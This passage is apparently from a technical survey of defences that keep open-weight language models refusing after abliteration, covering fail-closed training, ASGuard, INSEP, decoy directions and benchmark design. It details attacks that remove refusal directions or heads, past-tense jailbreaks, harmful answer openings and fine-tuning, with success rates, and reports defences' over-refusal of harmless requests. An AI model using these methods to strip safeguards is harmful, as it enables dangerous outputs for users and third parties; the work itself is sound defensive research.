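Training in one internal state may therefore not carry over to the other. This supports training the model in the attacked state, but the intact model also needs its own training and tests. Refusal may carry over better than an arbitrary habit like producing a marker string, and it partly did in the data-only version of INSEP.

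Russinovich's defence lets abliteration remove refusal but trains the model to give plausible answers that contain a serious mistake once refusal is removed. In seven of eight models, judges found such a mistake in 51% to 90% of answers to hazardous requests after the attack. An attacker can recover some correct answers by sampling many times and comparing the results.

### Fail-closed alignment: removing every direction found so far

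An electric lock fails open if a power cut unlocks it and fails closed if it stays locked. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models fails open, because suppressing one direction is enough to defeat it even where several directions can produce it. Their method, published in February 2026, tries to build refusal that survives the loss of any one direction:

1. Find the direction whose removal does most to disable refusal in the current model. The search starts from the average difference and improves it with the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
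2. Add the direction to a list, and build a projection that removes everything on the list.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts with the projection active at every layer and position. On harmless prompts, remove nothing and keep the model's outputs close to the original's.
4. Return to the first step.

Coalson and Hong ran this loop ten times, then kept the version that gave the fewest harmful answers on 50 separate prompts, most written as jailbreaks.

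The projection after $k$ rounds is

$$h' = h - Q_kQ_k^{\top}h,$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the $k$ directions on the list. Suppose the first two directions are the first two axes of a three-dimensional space. The projection turns $(3, 2, 5)$ into $(0, 0, 5)$, so the model has to refuse using the third axis. If the training removed only the latest direction, it would leave $(3, 0, 5)$, and the model could go back to using the first.

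Coalson and Hong trained a second copy of Llama-3-8B, removing only the latest direction each time. In both copies, adding any one of five of the ten directions made the model refuse at least a fifth of harmless requests. But with all ten removed together, the second copy answered 97% of harmful requests, while the copy trained with the full method answered 1%. A model can evidently have several directions that trigger refusal without any of them serving as a backup, so testing for backups requires removing the directions together.

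However, some of the ten directions are weaker backups than others. In the fully trained Llama, the last five were almost inactive on harmful prompts, perhaps because refusal had moved into a form that no single direction captures. The model also remained vulnerable through a new direction, found by gradient search, which led it to answer 17% of harmful requests, far more than removing the ten known ones did.

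The table shows results before and after training. The jailbreak column gives the average percentage of harmful answers across six kinds of attack, and the next two columns give that percentage after removing one direction. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Model | Jailbreaks | Average direction removed | Optimised direction removed | Harmless requests answered |
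|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2 → 1.0 | 66.5 → 1.5 | 63.5 → 0 | 72 → 46 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9 → 0.5 | 92.0 → 0 | 93.0 → 17.0 | 98 → 92 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9 → 1.1 | 91.0 → 0 | 93.0 → 1.5 | 98 → 88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5 → 4.6 | 60.0 → 0 | 44.0 → 0 | 100 → 76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5 → 1.1 | – | – | 94 → 96 |

Average accuracy on six tests of general ability fell by at most 0.9 points. The main drawback was over-refusal, which was severe in Llama-2 and noticeable in Gemma-2-9B. The last column may understate over-refusal, because the training data included 200 prompts from the same benchmark as the 50 test prompts.

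Some of the protection could come from refusal training alone. Training models to refuse after harmful openings, without removing anything during training, also cut the success rate of attacks that remove the average direction to 2% or less on three of four models. But those three models refused most of the harmless requests that sounded suspicious.

The fail-closed models were still vulnerable to attacks that begin the model's answer with harmful text. Averaged over all five models, the success rate of these attacks fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but Llama-3-8B, which had withstood the removal of ten directions, still continued harmfully at least 83.5% of the time. It was always trained to refuse from the first word, so its backups may not work once an answer has begun.

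Coalson and Hong also removed neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. They counted any reply without a stock refusal as harmful. By this measure, three of four undefended models gave harmful answers at least 85% of the time after losing less than 8% of their general accuracy. The fail-closed versions lost about 19% before reaching that rate, so training against the removal of directions gave some protection against the removal of neurons too. Coalson and Hong did not remove attention heads.

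The training data consist of 5,000 harmful prompts with the model's own refusals and 4,700 harmless ones with its own answers. The search for directions uses separate prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, training on the model's own refusals gave a jailbreak success rate 46.8% lower than training on refusals written by another model. Coalson and Hong mainly consider an attacker who writes prompts, as in ReFAT.

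Each weight update takes about two forward and two backward passes. On Gemma-2-2B, most of the benefit came within six or seven rounds, and training on a quarter of the data reduced jailbreak success to 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for the full dataset. Using average differences instead of optimised directions would save little computation. When the researchers tried this, jailbreak success was equally low, but general accuracy dropped by 5.1%. They suspect that average differences overlap with ordinary concepts.

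### ASGuard: scaling the heads behind one jailbreak

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) target a known weakness in which a model refuses a harmful request in the present tense but complies when the same request is in the past tense. They look for the individual attention heads that help this attack succeed. A defender wants to reduce the influence of these heads rather than protect them.

To find the heads, they ran 100 harmful requests through each model in both tenses, with 20 rewordings per tense. They separated the cases where only the past tense worked from those where the model refused both. For each group they then scored the connections inside the model. If component $u$ outputs $z_u$ on the past-tense prompt and $z'_u$ on the present-tense one, the score of its connection to component $v$ is

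$$\text{score}(u\to v) = (z_u - z'_u)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial(\text{input of } v)}\bigg|_{z' + \frac{k}{m}(z-z')}.$$

This multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the average sensitivity of the loss, measured at $m$ points between the two runs. The product estimates the effect of activation patching without the need to patch each connection separately. Park and colleagues kept the heads that appeared only where the jailbreak had worked.

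Setting those heads to zero lowered the jailbreak's success by 4 to 13 points, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. To get more out of the same heads, the researchers learned a multiplier for every channel of each head's output:

$$r_h' = r_h \odot s_h.$$

Here $r_h$ is the head's result before the output matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies it by $s_h$ entry by entry. Training freezes the model's weights and adjusts only the multipliers until the model refuses past-tense requests. There are very few multipliers, about 1,400 for Llama-3.1-8B.

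The last step holds the multipliers fixed while fine-tuning the model's weights on refusals, then removes the multipliers. Park and colleagues reason that the model learns to refuse by routes that bypass the suppressed heads, and keeps those routes afterwards. The table shows the percentage of past-tense attacks that succeeded at each stage, followed by the percentage of difficult harmless requests that each model refused.

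| Model | Original | Heads set to zero | Scaling only | ASGuard | Harmless refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 29 | 13 | 8 | 28.9 → 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 41 | 37 | 8 | 12.9 → 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 | 34 | 26 | 19 | 70.5 → 88.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 | 22 | 17 | 9 | 43.5 → 69.2 |

The final fine-tuning also repaired damage from the scaling. On Gemma, scaling alone cut the MMLU score from 72.2 to 50.3, and the full method restored it to 72.2.

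After training, Qwen refused more than five times as many difficult harmless requests as before (last column). That increase would be hard to accept in everyday use, although Park and colleagues describe the balance between safety and usefulness as optimal. ASGuard looks better when compared with plain fine-tuning. On OLMo, fine-tuning on a mix with 30% past-tense refusals reduced the attack's success rate to 8%, about the same as ASGuard, but the model then refused 91.8% of the difficult harmless requests, compared with 69.2% under ASGuard.

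The attack figures also need some caution, because the test requests appear to be the same 100 used to find the heads and train the multipliers. Results for attacks not used in training are more informative. For the Llama model trained against past-tense requests, the success rate of optimised suffixes fell from 15% to 1%, and that of an attack called LogiBreak fell from 30% to 15%.

When the researchers repeated the search on the trained Llama, ten of the original heads no longer appeared in the jailbreak's circuit and one still did. The heads had kept their function. A simple classifier could read a prompt's tense from one of them with 73.4% accuracy, up from 71.9% before the training. The rest of the model seems to have stopped treating the past tense as a sign of harmlessness.

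ASGuard therefore deliberately changes which heads influence refusal. But it needs both successful and failed examples of one known attack, and it is designed to block that attack. Park and colleagues did not test whether removing heads could disable the new routes to refusal. They add that the method depends on tracing a weakness to a few heads, and that some small models are too sensitive for it.

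### INSEP: making harmful and harmless activations overlap

The methods that remove a direction leave the attacker's measurement alone and prepare the model for the result. INSEP, the defence by Brugere and colleagues, tries to weaken the difference that the attacker measures. Let $p(x)$ be the position of prompt $x$ along the refusal direction at one layer. The separability of harmful prompts $U$ and harmless prompts $S$ at that layer is

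$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_U[p] - \mathbb{E}_S[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_U[p] + \mathrm{Var}_S[p]}.$$

If activations average 6 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones, each with a variance of 1, then $d = 16/2 = 8$. Halving every activation gives averages of 3 and 1 and variances of 0.25, so $d$ is still 8. The model therefore has to bring the averages closer together or increase the variance within each group to lower $d$, because shrinking all its activations has no effect.

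Each training step begins with a large random batch of prompts. The method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then finds the axis along which the harmful prompts lie farthest from the average harmless one. It picks the prompts in the batch that this axis separates most clearly, and training reduces $d$ on those. The axis must be fixed before the prompts are picked because, with more dimensions than prompts, some direction separates any batch perfectly. The selection simulates the attacker, and it picks different prompts as the model changes. It may not need to be exact, since a cruder version with randomly chosen harmless prompts worked almost as well.

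Making the prompts inseparable would be easy if the model could simply forget what harm is. Three further terms prevent this:

$$L = \lambda_d\,\frac{d(\theta)}{d(\theta_0)} + \lambda_r\,\mathcal{R} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{C} + \lambda_p\,\mathcal{P}.$$

The first term divides separability by its value before training. $\mathcal{R}$ keeps the original model's refusals likely on harmful prompts, $\mathcal{C}$ keeps the original model's answers likely on harmless ones, and $\mathcal{P}$ trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening. INSEP leaves out prompts that the original model handled wrongly, so the model doesn't learn to repeat those mistakes. It trains on separate pools of harmful and harmless prompts, with the model's own replies.

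A low $d$ makes the direction harder to estimate, but not impossible. As a rough model, suppose activations vary equally in $m$ directions and the attacker uses $n$ prompts of each kind. The squared cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the true one is then about

$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{d}{d + m/n}.$$

With $m = 100$ and 128 prompts of each kind, the cosine is 0.95 when $d = 8$ and 0.34 when $d = 0.1$. With 5,000 prompts of each kind, the cosine rises to 0.91 even at $d = 0.1$. Someone who has downloaded the model can run that many prompts through it.

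Much of the protection must therefore come from refusal no longer depending on the direction. This would explain why removing a direction that still separated the prompts did little harm after INSEP training.

This aim is nearly the opposite of that of Abu Shairah and colleagues, who train models on extended refusals and treat the distance remaining between the average harmful and harmless activations after an attack as a sign that the defence worked. At each layer, the square of that distance is the numerator of $d$, because the refusal direction runs from one average to the other. INSEP shrinks the distance, relative to the spread of the prompts, before any attack. Both kinds of model keep refusing after abliteration, which is another sign that this distance is a poor guide to refusal.

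INSEP assumes an attacker who compares averages. Suppose half of the harmful prompts are at 1 along some axis, half are at −1, and all harmless prompts are at 0. The averages are equal, so $d$ is 0 and comparing them would not reveal the axis. An MLP can still detect harm from the distance to 0 and refuse every harmful prompt, but an attacker who compared the spread of the two groups would find the axis immediately.

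Newer attacks do compare the spread of activations. Brugere and colleagues describe one that matches both the average and the spread of harmful activations to those of harmless ones, but they did not test INSEP against it. They also did not test INSEP against an attacker who optimises a direction on the defended model, which was the more damaging attack on the fail-closed Llama.

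## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

Anyone who downloads a defended model can study it before attacking. They can recompute the refusal direction, measure it at a different layer or token position, or rank the heads again. A test can only try a finite list of attacks $A$. If $a(\theta)$ is the defended model after attack $a$, the worst result in the test is

$$H_{\text{test}} = \max_{a\in A}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{harm}\big(f_{a(\theta)}(x)\big)\Big] \;\le\; H_{\text{attacker}}.$$

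Adding attacks to the list can raise the left side but never lower it. Testing can therefore prove that a defence is weak, but not that it is strong.

### A test procedure

1. Write down what the attacker has: text access only, control of the running program, or the weights. Note whether they also have the undefended original.
2. Compute the target from the defended model. For a direction, collect new activations at several layers and token positions. For heads, rank them again and draw a new exposure curve.
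3. Run several kinds of attack, including one that the training did not simulate, and report the worst result as well as the average.
4. Run each attack on the undefended model to confirm that it works. Repeat it on random components, such as random directions, or random heads from the same layers.
5. Train the defence several times with different random seeds, and attack each copy several times with different samples of prompts.
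6. Score the replies for harm. Separately, check whether they are coherent and answer the question directly, how many harmless requests the model refuses, and how much general ability it keeps.

The first step can decide the outcome, because an attacker who has the undefended original can simply use that. Several defences therefore rely on the developer releasing only the defended version. Muhamed and colleagues assume this too, but they also suggest that hosting platforms could harden models already in circulation, for which the assumption would often be false.

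An attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the model. Brugere and colleagues tested this with 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B. The INSEP-trained model's harm score reached 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model, and all seven defences they tested ended within 0.07 of the undefended score. They left fine-tuning out of their main benchmark, partly because it did not distinguish the defences. The benchmark results therefore apply to attackers who edit the weights without training, or who write the start of the model's answer.

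A weak attack can make a poor defence look good. Russinovich accepted an attack only if the attacked model refused at most 20% of a reserved set of prompts, produced degenerate text on at most 25%, and gave answers that were actually harmful. He checked this before looking at how well the defence worked, and when an attack failed the check, he searched for a stronger one. The rule suits his defence, which lets the attacker remove refusal and corrupts the answers that follow. But a defence that preserves refusal could make every attack fail the check. For such defences, the tester should show that the attack works on the undefended model and search at least as hard for one that works on the defended model.

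Attacking random components shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Russinovich used a judge's labels to search for directions whose removal would stop the false answers. Removing the directions he found helped the attacker by at most about 0.09 more than removing random ones.

The number of independent prompts also matters. If none of 100 gets a harmful answer, the true rate could still be about 3%. Answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so Russinovich computes confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts. He also keeps some prompts aside and scores them once, after choosing the final version of each model.

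### Decoy directions and repeated measurement

A defence from September 2026 demonstrates why the attacker's target needs recomputing. Decoy direction optimisation, by Muhamed and colleagues, leaves the model's refusal mechanism in place and tries to mislead the attacker's measurement. It rewrites a few MLP neurons so that each one reads the strength of the refusal signal, $a$, and writes a decoy along a direction $u$ at right angles to refusal:

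$$\text{decoy} = s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u.$$

Here $s$ and $\beta$ set the strength, and $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. When $a$ is large and positive, doubling it roughly quadruples the decoy. When $a$ is negative, the decoy is very small. The decoy is therefore much larger on harmful prompts, and the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts points mostly along $u$.

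A two-dimensional example shows how this protects refusal. Suppose that on harmful prompts, an early layer writes a decoy of 10 and a later layer writes a refusal signal of 2. Harmless prompts get neither. After the later layer, the measured difference between harmful and harmless prompts is $(2, 10)$, where the first coordinate is refusal and the second is the decoy.

The attacker now removes the measured direction at every layer. At the early layer, this eliminates the decoy. When the later layer then writes $(2, 0)$, the attack removes only the part that lies along $(2, 10)$:

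$$(2, 0) - \tfrac{4}{104}\,(2, 10) \approx (1.92,\, -0.38).$$

About 96% of the refusal signal remains. But if the attacker measures again with the first removal still active, the difference is $(1.92, -0.38)$, which is nearly all refusal. Removing that direction as well leaves nothing, so in this example the attacker needs one extra round of measurement to get past the decoy.

Muhamed and colleagues ran this kind of attack on Llama-3-8B for up to eight rounds, keeping all earlier removals active. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model answered, with the worst round in the fourth column. The last column is a conversation score out of 10. The undefended model scored 7.89 before any attack. Representation rerouting (RR) and RepBend are training methods that change how a model represents harmful requests internally.

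| Defence | One removal | Search for the best removal | Up to eight rounds | Conversation score after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | – | – |
| RR | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 5.90 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 4.01 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 6.17 |
| Decoys, one group | 1.8 | 18.0 | – | – |
| Decoys, eight groups | – | – | 65 | 5.82 |

When the attacker recomputed the target, the attack's success rate against decoys rose back to 65%. This figure can't be compared directly with the 1.8%, because the two come from different versions of the defence and were scored differently. Still, the attack succeeded at least 58% of the time against every defence in the table that faced repeated measurement, including the three that rely on training. ReFAT's 60% probably makes it look more effective than it was, since the model's conversation score fell to 2.46 after the first round,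 and a model that writes nonsense gives few harmful answers.

Increasing the number of prompts of each kind used for the measurement from 32 to 1,024 didn't help the attacker, and the success rate stayed between 6% and 12%. A larger sample reduces noise, which should help against INSEP, but it doesn't correct the shift that the decoy causes in the average.

If the total strength of the decoys is limited to $B$, adding more makes each one weaker. Each of $k$ equal decoys can have a strength of at most $B/\sqrt{k}$, so each of four can be only half as strong as a single decoy. In one test, going from one group of decoys to four raised the success rate of attacks that remove a single direction from 10% to 27%, but lowered the rate for attacks that remove 16 directions at once from 5% to 2%. In another test from the same work, removing 16 directions succeeded 39% of the time against a single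 group, rather than 5%, so these figures depend heavily on the set-up.

Adaptive attacks also threaten defences unrelated to refusal. In 2025, attacks guided by a model's attention often succeeded against models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection.

### The INSEP benchmark

Brugere and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far of defences against abliteration, covering seven defences, five attacks and eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four attacks edit the weights: removing the refusal direction, removing it and adding an offset, removing several local directions, and an automated search for the best removal. The fifth begins the model's answer with harmful text. For the weight edits, the researchers re-estimated the directions on every defended model.

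The experiment used three separately trained copies of each model for each defence. The first three attacks were run on each copy with three samples of prompts, and the other two were run once per copy, giving 33 harm measurements for each combination of defence and model.

Besides INSEP, ART, ReFAT and latent adversarial training (LAT), the benchmark includes RR, Booster and AMRA. Booster defends against harmful fine-tuning. AMRA, from *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), edits the weights so that random substitutes replace the activations that carry refusal, then adjusts later layers to respond as they did before.

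The benchmark combines harm, quality and knowledge in one score:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\, \text{directness},\, 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\Big(1,\, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\Big).$$

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that really try to answer the question. Using the minimum keeps a good result on one quality measure from making up for a bad result on another.

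On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP's harm scores under the five attacks were 0.052, 0.056, 0.076, 0.171 and 0.022, which average 0.075. Its lowest quality measure was 0.936, because it refused 6.4% of harmless requests, and it lost no general knowledge. Its score is therefore

$$(1 - 0.075) \times 0.936 \times 1 \approx 0.865.$$

An attacker would choose the most damaging attack, the automated search. Replacing the average harm with 0.171 gives

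$$(1 - 0.171) \times 0.936 \times 1 \approx 0.776.$$

The table shows results for all the defences on this model. The first five number columns are harm scores, and "Quality" is the lowest of the three quality measures.

| Defence | Remove direction | Add offset | Several directions | Search | Opening | Quality | Score, average attack | Score, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.865 | 0.776 |
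| ART | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.607 | 0.376 |
| Booster | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.552 | 0.205 |
| LAT | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.533 | 0.114 |
| None | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.470 | 0.145 |
| RR | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.459 | 0.086 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.419 | 0.395 |
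| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.292 | 0.147 |

ReFAT scored 0.292, well below the undefended model's 0.470. Its quality measure was the best in the table, so the lower score comes entirely from harm. ReFAT barely reduced the harm from removing the refusal direction, and it made the model about five times as vulnerable to harmful openings and three times as vulnerable to the removal of several directions.

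That benchmark result is hard to reconcile with the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, in which ReFAT reduced the success rate of attacks that remove one direction from 85.1% to 4.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 90.7% to 8.4% on Qwen3-8B. The reduction was much smaller on two other models. Differences in implementation may explain some of the disagreement. Brugere and colleagues rebuilt ReFAT from its published description and ran it with default settings, while Muhamed and colleagues used a released model for Llama-3 and tried several settings on the others. The benchmark result is a good reason to test ReFAT before relying on it, but it doesn't show that the idea behind ReFAT is wrong.

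### How broken models earn low harm scores

AMRA had the lowest average harm on Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.063 compared with 0.075 for INSEP, so it would rank first if the benchmark measured only harm. But the harm classifier labels gibberish as safe, and only 54% of AMRA's replies were coherent and 53% direct. Its MMLU score also fell from 78.2 to 66.3.

Other defences earned low harm scores in similar ways on other models:

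| Defence and model | Harm | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LAT, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.003 | Refused 87% of harmless requests |
| AMRA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.007 | Only 17% of replies were direct |
| RR, Mistral-7B | 0.011 | Only 62% of replies were coherent |

The same thing happened to INSEP when the researchers dropped the term that trains it to answer harmless requests. Average harm on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.056 to 0.031, which looks like an improvement, but the overall score dropped from 0.878 to 0.486. (These figures come from a separate set of training runs.)

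There were some signs of this in AMRA's original tests. Truong scored how firmly the models refused, with higher scores meaning firmer refusal. With the refusal direction removed, Gemma-2-9B scored −16.0 without AMRA and −1.3 with it, compared with about 7 before any attack. However, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. On Llama-3-8B, the defence did little harm, but it also raised the refusal score much less, from 5.7 to 7.8. Truong tested only one attack on two models and did not score coherence or directness.

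Truong also chose AMRA's settings separately for each model, while the benchmark mostly used one set of defaults. When Brugere and colleagues searched for better settings on Qwen2.5-7B, AMRA's score rose from about 0.42 to 0.74. Its results with the default settings also varied so widely between training runs (standard deviation about 0.34) that a single run could have made it look like one of the best defences or one of the worst.

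A persistent user might get past evasive replies. Among 500 replies by an ART-trained Llama-3.2-1B to harmful prompts, the researchers found 163 evasive non-answers, such as claims not to understand the request. They followed up on each one by asking the model to continue or by repeating the prompt. None of the follow-ups produced a harmful reply, and 159 produced the same non-answer word for word. However, a model that responded to ordinary questions this way would not be very useful.

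### Results across eight models

| Defence | Average harm | Score, average attack | Score, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| RR | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

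INSEP had the highest average-attack score on all eight models and the highest worst-attack score on seven. The exception was Mistral-7B, where RR scored 0.581 and INSEP 0.559, although more than a third of RR's replies there were incoherent. INSEP was weaker on Mistral than on any other model, with harm scores from 0.23 to 0.37. On Phi-4, it refused 22% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Every other defence scored below the undefended model on at least one model.

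The results for LAT show most clearly why testers should vary the attack. LAT would look nearly perfect or barely useful to a tester who used only one attack, depending on which one. Its average harm was 0.003 under harmful openings and 0.043 under removal with an offset, but 0.436 under plain removal and 0.506 under the automated search.

The attack that does the most damage to an undefended model may be a poor test of a defence. The automated search was the strongest attack on all eight undefended models. Against INSEP, it was among the weakest on average (0.081), and removing several local directions was the strongest (0.113). Brugere and colleagues explain that the search starts from the difference between averages, which INSEP's training has made nearly useless. The attack on local directions uses information that the training does not alter.

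INSEP also has a weakness that appears only when the attacker varies the token position they measure. Its training acts on activations at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3.2-1B, an attacker who searched the last five positions could raise the defended model's worst harm score to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Extending INSEP's training to all five positions lowered that score to 0.133 but took 500 training steps instead of 150.

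### How far to trust the ranking

Brugere and colleagues designed both INSEP and the benchmark that ranks it first. They release no defended models, so anyone else who wants to attack INSEP has to retrain it. INSEP's lead is large, especially under the worst attack, but independent researchers need to confirm it.

The rival defences ran mostly at default settings, which did not suit every model. RR, for example, left Qwen2.5-7B almost unchanged. To check how much this mattered, the researchers made 100 attempts to find better settings on that model for each of INSEP and four rivals. The best versions they report scored 0.763 for RR, 0.743 for AMRA, 0.730 for ART and 0.398 for ReFAT. The best INSEP version scored 0.949. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not run this search on the other seven models.

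The tuned RR also shows how an average can hide one successful attack. Four attacks gave it harm scores below 0.04, but plain removal of the refusal direction gave 0.824. If it were scored only on its worst attack, it would get about 0.16. The search for settings had measured harm under only two of the five attacks, and plain removal was not one of them.

INSEP had an advantage against harmful openings because it trains on them, as ART does but most of the other defences don't. This explains little of INSEP's lead. Without that attack, INSEP's average score across the eight models is 0.789, and the next best is ART's 0.540. Leaving the attack out does put ART slightly ahead on Mistral-7B, by 0.621 to 0.615.

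The prompts used to estimate the refusal direction largely overlap INSEP's training pool, which could make its protection look more general than it is. INSEP remained effective when the attacker used a separate set of prompts, but the researchers report that check only for Llama-3.2-1B.

The most serious gap is that no attack used gradients to search for the direction that lowers refusal most in the defended model. An attack of this kind weakened the fail-closed Llama-3-8B. The automated search tuned only the layer, strength and number of directions to remove. Until someone tries a gradient-based search on INSEP, the worst-attack score of 0.741 is best read as an upper limit.

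The benchmark also leaves out several defences, including extended refusals, head dropout, fail-closed training and decoy directions. None of its attacks removes attention heads, so even INSEP's high score is no evidence that refusal would survive the loss of a few important heads. Researchers would need to add head removal to the attacks to compare head dropout fairly with the other defences. Running that attack on INSEP would also show whether making directions harder to exploit makes refusal less dependent on particular heads.
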